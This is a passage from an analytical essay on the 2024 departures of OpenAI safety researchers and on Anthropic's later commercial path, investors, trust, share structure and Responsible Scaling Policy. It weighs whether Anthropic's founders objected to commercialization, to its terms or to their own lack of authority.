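Leike and Sutskever left within hours of each other in May 2024, according to *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues* (Hetzner, 2024). They had led Superalignment, a team that OpenAI announced in July 2023 with the goal of working out within four years how to align AI systems much smarter than people.

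Leike's first public statement was "I resigned", which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *OpenAI: Exodus*. Leike soon explained that he had joined because he thought OpenAI would be the best place in the world for this research, but that he had been disagreeing with its leaders, as Quartz reported. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI co-founder John Schulman joins rival LLM developer Anthropic* quotes him as saying that his team had been "sailing against the wind". He also complained that safety had come second to "shiny products".

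Leike publicly blamed OpenAI's focus on products within days of leaving, before he had announced a new employer. None of Anthropic's founders is known to have complained so directly in public when they left. Leike joined Anthropic later that month, so he may already have been in talks with the company, but he had also just given up one of the most prominent jobs in his field.

Compute was one of Leike's grievances. When OpenAI launched the Superalignment team, it promised 20% of "the compute secured so far", as Leike put it to Filan. Later reports put the team's actual share at 1–2% of the company's compute, which OpenAI denies.

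The 20% and 2% figures have different denominators. OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had secured by July 2023, a fixed amount that would become a smaller share of the total as its supply grew. For growth alone to reduce that share to 2%, the total would have had to grow tenfold in the ten months before Leike left, which is hard to believe.

On a reading more favourable to OpenAI, the July 2023 total meant one year's supply, and the company intended to hand over the promised fifth in equal parts over four years. The team would then receive 5% of that total each year, which would be only 2% of the company's annual supply if that supply grew two and a half times. OpenAI could have kept its promise on those terms, but the team would have received far less than most people who heard "20%" must have assumed. If the reports are accurate, OpenAI either broke its promise or had promised much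 less than it seemed to.

Amodei, who had at times controlled half of OpenAI's compute, did not complain of a shortage. Leike's departure fits the popular story about commercialization much better than Amodei's does.

### How alike the cases were

| Case | Power of those who lost | Immediate dispute | Public reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic group, 2020–21 | Ran research, safety and policy, but Altman could overrule them | Amodei's reporting line and refusal to work with Brockman | A focused bet on safety; in later years, distrust |
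| Board, November 2023 | Could dismiss the chief executive | Altman's conduct towards the board | Lack of candour |
| Leike, May 2024 | Co-led one research team | Priorities and resources | Safety came second to products |

Distrust of Altman connects the first two cases most clearly, and it also appears among the people who left in 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, a safety researcher who left that spring, said he had gradually lost trust in the leadership's ability to handle AGI responsibly. The immediate disputes were quite different. The Anthropic split can fairly be called an early case of senior people concluding that they could not rely on Altman, but it is a weaker example of a safety team losing resources to products.

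Other former employees' silence is hard to interpret. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI's exit terms could cancel a former employee's vested equity (shares already earned) for breaking a promise not to criticize the company. Hilton revealed that he had signed such an agreement, which also forbade him to disclose it. It is not public whether the Anthropic group accepted anything similar. If they did, this could partly explain why they spoke so mildly about OpenAI in 2021 and 2022.

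Some departures do not fit the pattern. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, moved to Anthropic in August 2024 to focus on alignment and return to hands-on technical work, Data Center Dynamics reported. He said he was not leaving for lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI. He was in a position to know, having just served on the safety and security committee that the company set up after Leike left, though he may have been sparing old colleagues.

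Miles Brundage's exit that October is more ambiguous. He wanted more freedom to publish, but OpenAI also disbanded his team, which advised on readiness for AGI. The Obsolete Newsletter took this as another step away from the company's original mission. Grouping such cases together can exaggerate the pattern, because large, fast-growing companies lose people all the time and outsiders pay most attention to departures that seem to confirm their suspicions.

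Alignment research at OpenAI grew after the split, which is the best evidence that safety did not steadily lose ground there. Hilton counted about 30 people doing this research in August 2022, twenty months after Amodei left. OpenAI had by then opened its API to far more customers, so selling models had not stopped it from hiring people to work on safety. Leike's resignation suggests that even a larger safety staff could lose when competing with products for resources.

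## What Anthropic's own commercial path shows

Leike left OpenAI over its priorities and joined Anthropic, which also sells AI models. Anthropic's founders have run the company for almost six years, and their choices are evidence about what they had objected to at OpenAI.

Anthropic's commercial path can be judged by a standard Dario Amodei set in his parting memo at OpenAI. According to To Vima, he described the ideal AI company as 75% public good and 25% market, with safety research counted as public good and products as market.

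If the founders had objected to selling models at all, they would probably have avoided it at Anthropic, or sold as little as they could. If they had objected to the terms OpenAI accepted and doubted Altman's honesty, they would probably have been willing to sell, but under different rules and with investors who had less power over the company. If they had mainly wanted authority, they would probably have secured it for themselves and kept it as the company grew.

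These predictions overlap because someone who distrusts other people's judgement about safety will also want control. A company's conduct changes with its circumstances, so Anthropic's first two years are better evidence about the 2020 dispute than its conduct now.

### The legal form and the first investors

The founders set up Anthropic as a Delaware public benefit corporation. In its prospectus, Anthropic says its public purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Its directors must weigh this purpose against the interests of shareholders and of people materially affected by the company's conduct.

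This form protects directors who give up profit for the sake of the purpose. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that the form lets a board pursue both. But it does not rank them, and under Delaware law only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue to enforce the balance, so a member of the public who thought a model was dangerous could not sue.

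On paper, Anthropic's legal structure is weaker than OpenAI's 2019 structure, which capped returns and put the Charter ahead of them. If the founders had left because OpenAI's legal form was too commercial, they are unlikely to have chosen a more commercial one. Either they did not object strongly to the capped-profit company, or they no longer believed that documents like the Charter would restrain the people in charge.

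Anthropic raised its first $124 million in May 2021. The investors included Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, whose fortune paid for Open Philanthropy's grants. Both had given money to AI safety for years. Tallinn later wrote that the founders could easily have raised the same sum from venture capitalists, but seemed to him not to want such investors' profit motive to play a big part in their early strategy. About a year later Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, invested $500 million in non-voting shares.

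The choice of investors is consistent with the founders having objected to the terms of OpenAI's funding. They took an eighth of what Microsoft had promised OpenAI, from people who shared their worries. But they meant from the start to compete at the frontier, and they did not expect to rely on such money for long. Karen Hao quotes one of the people who left as saying "we're on a clock" if they wanted to leave and build something, because the cost of training the strongest models would keep going up.

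### Claude, withheld and then sold

Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research without releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic began offering Claude to the public in March 2023. Anthropic explained in *Core views on AI safety* that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed by then.

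Anthropic probably lost a great deal by delaying Claude's release, since ChatGPT became the product most people associate with AI, though nobody can know whether Claude would have done as well. The founders had a working model and few customers or large investors to please, and they waited about a year. Of all their decisions, this is the best evidence that they would have handled GPT-3 differently if OpenAI had let them.

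The reason they gave also shows why the restraint could hardly last under competition, since a company that only refuses to go first can sell almost anything once a rival has sold something similar.

The restraint weakened within weeks. In March 2023, Anthropic said in *Core views* that it did not wish to speed up progress in AI capabilities. In April, TechCrunch reported on a document in which Anthropic told investors that it planned to spend $1 billion over 18 months on a model ten times more capable than the strongest AI of the day. Later that year, Claude could accept prompts of 100,000 tokens, about three times as many as ChatGPT. In October 2024, Anthropic released an early version of an agent that operated a computer by itself.

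Some early supporters felt misled. A critic who raised the matter with several Anthropic employees said Moskovitz had sincerely believed that the company had a policy of not advancing the frontier. The employees replied that this had never been an explicit commitment, and that it might have described the company's priorities at the time. As with OpenAI's 2019 statement that it would concentrate on research and not on products, people who wanted a promise took a description of the company's present intentions as one.

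The founders did set some rules of their own for how Anthropic sells. Hagey and Jin mention a Super Bowl commercial in which Anthropic attacked OpenAI, without naming it, for deciding to put advertisements in its chatbot. The two companies do differ in how they make money, but Anthropic was plainly competing for customers when it promoted that difference in the most expensive advertising slot in America.

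### Money from Google and Amazon

Google invested in Anthropic in 2023, and Amazon had committed $8 billion by the end of 2024. Amazon had invested $18 billion by October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) reports that Amazon should own 14.7% of Anthropic and Google 13.7% once Anthropic lists its shares.

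In 2019 Microsoft obtained a veto over OpenAI's mergers and the exclusive right to supply its cloud computing. By contrast, Amazon and Google hold Anthropic stock that generally carries no votes, and Anthropic buys computing from both of them and from Microsoft. If one supplier objected to a decision, Anthropic could move some of its work to another. This is what one would expect from people who thought OpenAI had given its investor too much power. However, Anthropic blacked out large parts of its commercial contracts when it published them, so outsiders cannot rule out that a partner has a right of approval.

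Investors also don't need votes to apply pressure. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that the published contracts let Google tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Anthropic agreed in writing to this link between its sales and the funding it can raise, though it kept the targets secret. Musk's lawyers had to rely on hints to argue that Microsoft held back half of its money to press OpenAI to commercialize.

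Amazon and Google also sell Anthropic its computing. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed minimum payments of $44.9 billion to Microsoft, $110.0 billion to Amazon and $121.3 billion to Google in an amended filing, due even if it doesn't use the capacity. The minimum owed to Amazon is six times what Amazon has invested in Anthropic. *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Amazon also booked a gain of $16.8 billion on Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026. In 2019, Microsoft's finance chief expected the company to earn more from OpenAI's cloud bills than from its capped return on the investment. Amazon likewise earns cloud revenue from Anthropic, but its investment return has no cap.

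Anthropic also depends on its partners for sales. In the first half of 2026, 48% of its revenue came through cloud companies' marketplaces, up from 11% in 2023. Anthropic avoided having one powerful partner by having several, which now supply its machines and own more than a quarter of its stock.

### The position in late 2026

*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) puts Anthropic's revenue at $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, and its spending commitments at about $895 billion, mostly for compute and infrastructure. At that quarter's rate, the commitments equal about thirteen years of revenue. Anthropic can meet them only if its sales keep growing fast, but its quarter-over-quarter growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third.

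The company also made an operating loss of $567 million. It blamed expensive short-term computing contracts, and its costs included $2 billion in charges for matching employees' donations to charity. Without those charges it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, so the loss doesn't suggest financial trouble. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, enough for about two years of operating expenses at the third quarter's level.

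Anthropic could therefore afford to hold back a model for some months. But it had little to lose by waiting in 2022, whereas in 2026 it has large customers, suppliers it must pay even if a release is delayed, and a contract that links funding to revenue. A delay would now cost far more and draw more complaints.

This company is hard to compare with Amodei's ideal because nobody has reported what the percentages in his memo measured. A large training run produces a model that the company can sell and safety researchers can study, so an accountant could put its cost under either heading. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) assesses the company under five aims, such as solving the technical problems of AI safety, and includes a commentary from the trust that helps govern the company. Daniela Amodei writes in the foreword that she would not expect anyone to take its progress "on faith",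 but the report is still the company's assessment of itself. With revenue of $17 billion a quarter, the company would count as just 25% market only if public good were defined very generously.

### Who controls Anthropic

The founders set up an unusual trust to help choose the company's directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with no financial interest in the company, who choose a growing share of its directors and eventually a majority. The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. When Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined them in July, Anthropic (2026) repeated that trustees hold no shares in the company for their own benefit.

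By the autumn of 2026, the trust had the right to fill four of the board's seven seats. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026) worked out who held the other three in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. Common shareholders had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and investors with preferred stock had elected Yasmin Razavi of Spark Capital. The trust had chosen Reed Hastings of Netflix, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, and its fourth seat had been empty since May.

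That vacancy left three directors whom the trust had chosen and three whom it had not. In early October the trust had a nominal majority, but Dario Amodei, as chief executive, had the casting vote. Amodei, who had asked to report directly to the board at OpenAI, sits on Anthropic's board, which his sister chairs.

The planned stock market listing would further strengthen the founders' position. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains the five classes of stock.

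| Class | Who holds it | What it decides | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and others | One vote a share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes, including the election of directors the trust does not choose | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Election of a majority of the board | No |
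| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |

Each co-founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares. Anthropic has put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a fund for public benefit. At that ratio, the seven founders together own roughly 10%. They would have just over half the general votes, and would keep those votes after giving away 80% of their shares, as each has pledged to do. The founders' share of the vote lapses if fewer than three of them remain for 90 days. If most of them cannot agree how to cast their votes, those votes follow the public's.

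The trust is the founders' best answer to the charge that they only wanted power, since people with that motive would not have let outsiders choose most of the board. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reports that the trust can also stop some company decisions. Anthropic has to notify the trust before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

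But others can remove the trust's power. Fortune (2026) reported in June that a supermajority of investors could terminate the arrangement. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the October prospectus that the founders could overrule the trust if the employees supported them. Needing that support limits the founders, because many employees joined for the mission. However, employees who go to work for a competitor lose their special voting stock, even if they quit over safety.

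The trust's independence is also open to doubt. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that one trustee, the former California judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left in August to become an Anthropic executive. A trustee who might want such a job has a reason not to annoy the people who could offer it. Critics complain that the trust has chosen board members for their skill at building large companies and has been slow to fill vacancies. An Anthropic employee replied that it was fine to take a few months to find the right person. Mowshowitz, who is friendlier to Anthropic than to OpenAI, thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

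In 2017 Brockman and Sutskever refused to let Musk control OpenAI because they believed no one should have that much power over AGI. Anthropic's founders have spread power among seven people and given the trust a check on that power, but their structure still relies on the character of a small group who trust one another.

### The Responsible Scaling Policy

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of conditions for training and releasing stronger models. It sorted models into safety levels, modeled on the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The more capable a model was of helping cause a catastrophe, the better Anthropic would have to guard it against theft and misuse. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release if the safeguards for the next level were not ready.

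At OpenAI, members of Amodei's group could object to the GPT-3 API, but they had no rule written in advance that could stop a launch, as a responsible scaling policy can. Paul Christiano, who had led OpenAI's alignment team and was by then one of Anthropic's trustees, supported such policies because they made a pause more likely if protections fell behind, but he said they could not replace regulation. Other people in AI safety objected to the name because it assumed that a company could keep scaling responsibly.

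Anthropic could change its Responsible Scaling Policy itself. A revision in October 2024 specified the safeguards that particular dangerous capabilities would require. The third version, in February 2026, dropped the central promise to stop development whenever safeguards were not ready. Anthropic reasoned that if one careful company stopped while others went on, the less careful ones would set the pace. In the new version, it separated what it would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do, and promised regular public reports on the risks of its models.

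The reasoning is respectable, but a company that found stopping too expensive would say the same thing. Anthropic's defenders can point out that it changed the policy openly, through a procedure the policy had always contained. One critic asked what the policy was for if Anthropic would predictably change it once it became costly to follow.

Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as showing that the company will let outside evaluators work inside it but will not slow down unless the whole industry does. He adds that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this.

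Anthropic's founders made these decisions without Altman. They weakened their strictest promise while they controlled the company, and they gave competition as the reason. OpenAI's 2018 Charter contained the same argument, that OpenAI needed to be at the cutting edge to have any influence.

### Did the founders speed up the race?

Some people who worry about AI think the founders' quarrel with OpenAI distracts from the harm both sides did. They argue that Amodei's group sped up the AI race while at OpenAI and again by founding a competitor.

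The first half of the case relies mostly on Hao's reporting. She writes that after GPT-2, Amodei argued for scaling up language models as fast as possible without releasing them immediately, so that OpenAI would be far enough ahead to have time for safety. He wanted to train GPT-3 on all 10,000 of the processors in Microsoft's new supercomputer at once, while some colleagues preferred to scale more gradually. Four of Anthropic's seven official co-founders co-wrote a January 2020 paper on scaling laws. The paper, which rivals could read, showed how a model's performance improves with more data, compute and parameters.

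The plan depended on OpenAI keeping its lead and not selling the result, but Altman sold it within months. The critics conclude that people who feared a race should not have built the system most likely to start one and then trusted someone else not to sell it.

One of the two other arguments for scaling in Amodei's circle was that somebody would do it anyway. The critics answer that Google had invented the underlying design but did not fully commit to large language models until it saw ChatGPT as a threat. They guess that such a product arrived at least a few years earlier because of OpenAI. That guess is impossible to check, and rivals were already building large language models before GPT-3.

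The other argument was about "hardware overhang". If developers went slowly while chips kept improving, someone might later use all the accumulated hardware at once and make a sudden, dangerous jump, so it would be safer to use the hardware as it became available. The critics reply that buying more chips leads manufacturers to produce more of them. Christiano thought in hindsight that the overhang had been real, and that avoiding it had probably done more good than the extra safety research a slower pace would have allowed.

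An Anthropic employee who joined in 2021 answered the critics in the same debate. The employee thought many of their factual claims were wrong and that Hao was not a reliable source on Anthropic. The employee also saw more basic disagreements with them, including over whether commercial success could be part of a good safety strategy. Before joining, and later as new questions arose, the employee had written down possible reasons to quit. These included a severe or willful violation of the scaling policy, misleading the public about it, and abolishing the trust without a good replacement. The employee judged that none of these had happened.

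This deserves some weight, because the employee had seen much that outsiders had not and had set the tests in advance. But the reply was brief and did not address the argument about speed in detail. Other participants objected that Anthropic's leaders had already let staff and the public keep a convenient misunderstanding of the policy, and that the trust had little influence in practice even if it still existed. A rule about quitting if the trust is abolished would not alert anyone if the trust only became weak.

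Another participant defended the founders by arguing that if everyone worried about AI refused to work on the strongest models, the people building them would be those who worried least, and progress would slow only slightly. Tallinn accepted that it was fair to criticise him for investing in a technology he feared. But he did not think refusing would obviously have been better, because the founders would have found the money elsewhere.

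Amodei defends Anthropic's commercial path by arguing that a competitor can start a "race to the top". If Anthropic sells a good model while following a stricter rule, other companies can no longer say that the rule is unaffordable, and their staff and customers can ask why they have not adopted it. He told Time that Anthropic wanted to pull the industry towards a state where "everyone can be the good guy".

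There is some evidence for this. OpenAI published a similar framework three months after Anthropic's scaling policy, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Governments were pressing all of them to act by then, so Anthropic cannot take all the credit. The effect can also reverse, because when the company with the strictest promise withdraws it over rivals' failure to match it, those rivals have less reason to keep their own.

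The argument also requires Anthropic to stay near the front, because other companies won't copy one that is losing. To lead a race to the top, Anthropic therefore has to keep building models good enough to compete in the ordinary race. That may be worth doing if its example greatly improves other companies' conduct, but the critics are right if those companies copy its products and ignore its rules.

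### Which predictions hold

The prediction that the founders would avoid selling models was wrong. They sold one within about two years, and some of them expected training costs to keep rising, so they foresaw when they left that they would need very large sums. The milder claim that they wanted commerce to be a smaller part of the company fits their first two years and Amodei's memo. It does not fit the company of late 2026, but no one can tell from that how sincere Amodei was in 2020.

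The prediction about terms and trust fits the evidence better. The founders chose sympathetic first investors, refused voting rights to their largest partners, bought from several suppliers, and wrote down conditions for releasing models. They later dropped the strictest of those conditions, and they accepted revenue targets they might have criticised at OpenAI. This record supports Amodei's 2024 statement that he had objected to how OpenAI commercialized, not to the fact that it did.

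The founders' conduct fits the prediction about authority most closely. They have kept the top jobs and the casting vote, and once the shares are listed they will hold a majority of general votes with only about a tenth of the stock. This is weak evidence of ambition, because people who had watched a chief executive overrule them on safety would also want these powers. The founders' pledges to give away most of their wealth suggest that money was not the main attraction, but do not show whether authority was, because the structure lets them give away their shares and keep control.

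None of this can show what would have happened if the founders had stayed at OpenAI. Amodei might have delayed ChatGPT, as OpenAI had delayed GPT-2, or he might have lost that argument, as the safety staff had lost the one over the API. OpenAI would have had one fewer strong competitor, and so perhaps less reason to hurry, but also no rival publishing a stricter policy for it to copy. Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause could mean that the founders would have given in to competitive pressure at OpenAI too, or that their leaving created some of the pressure they later gave in to.
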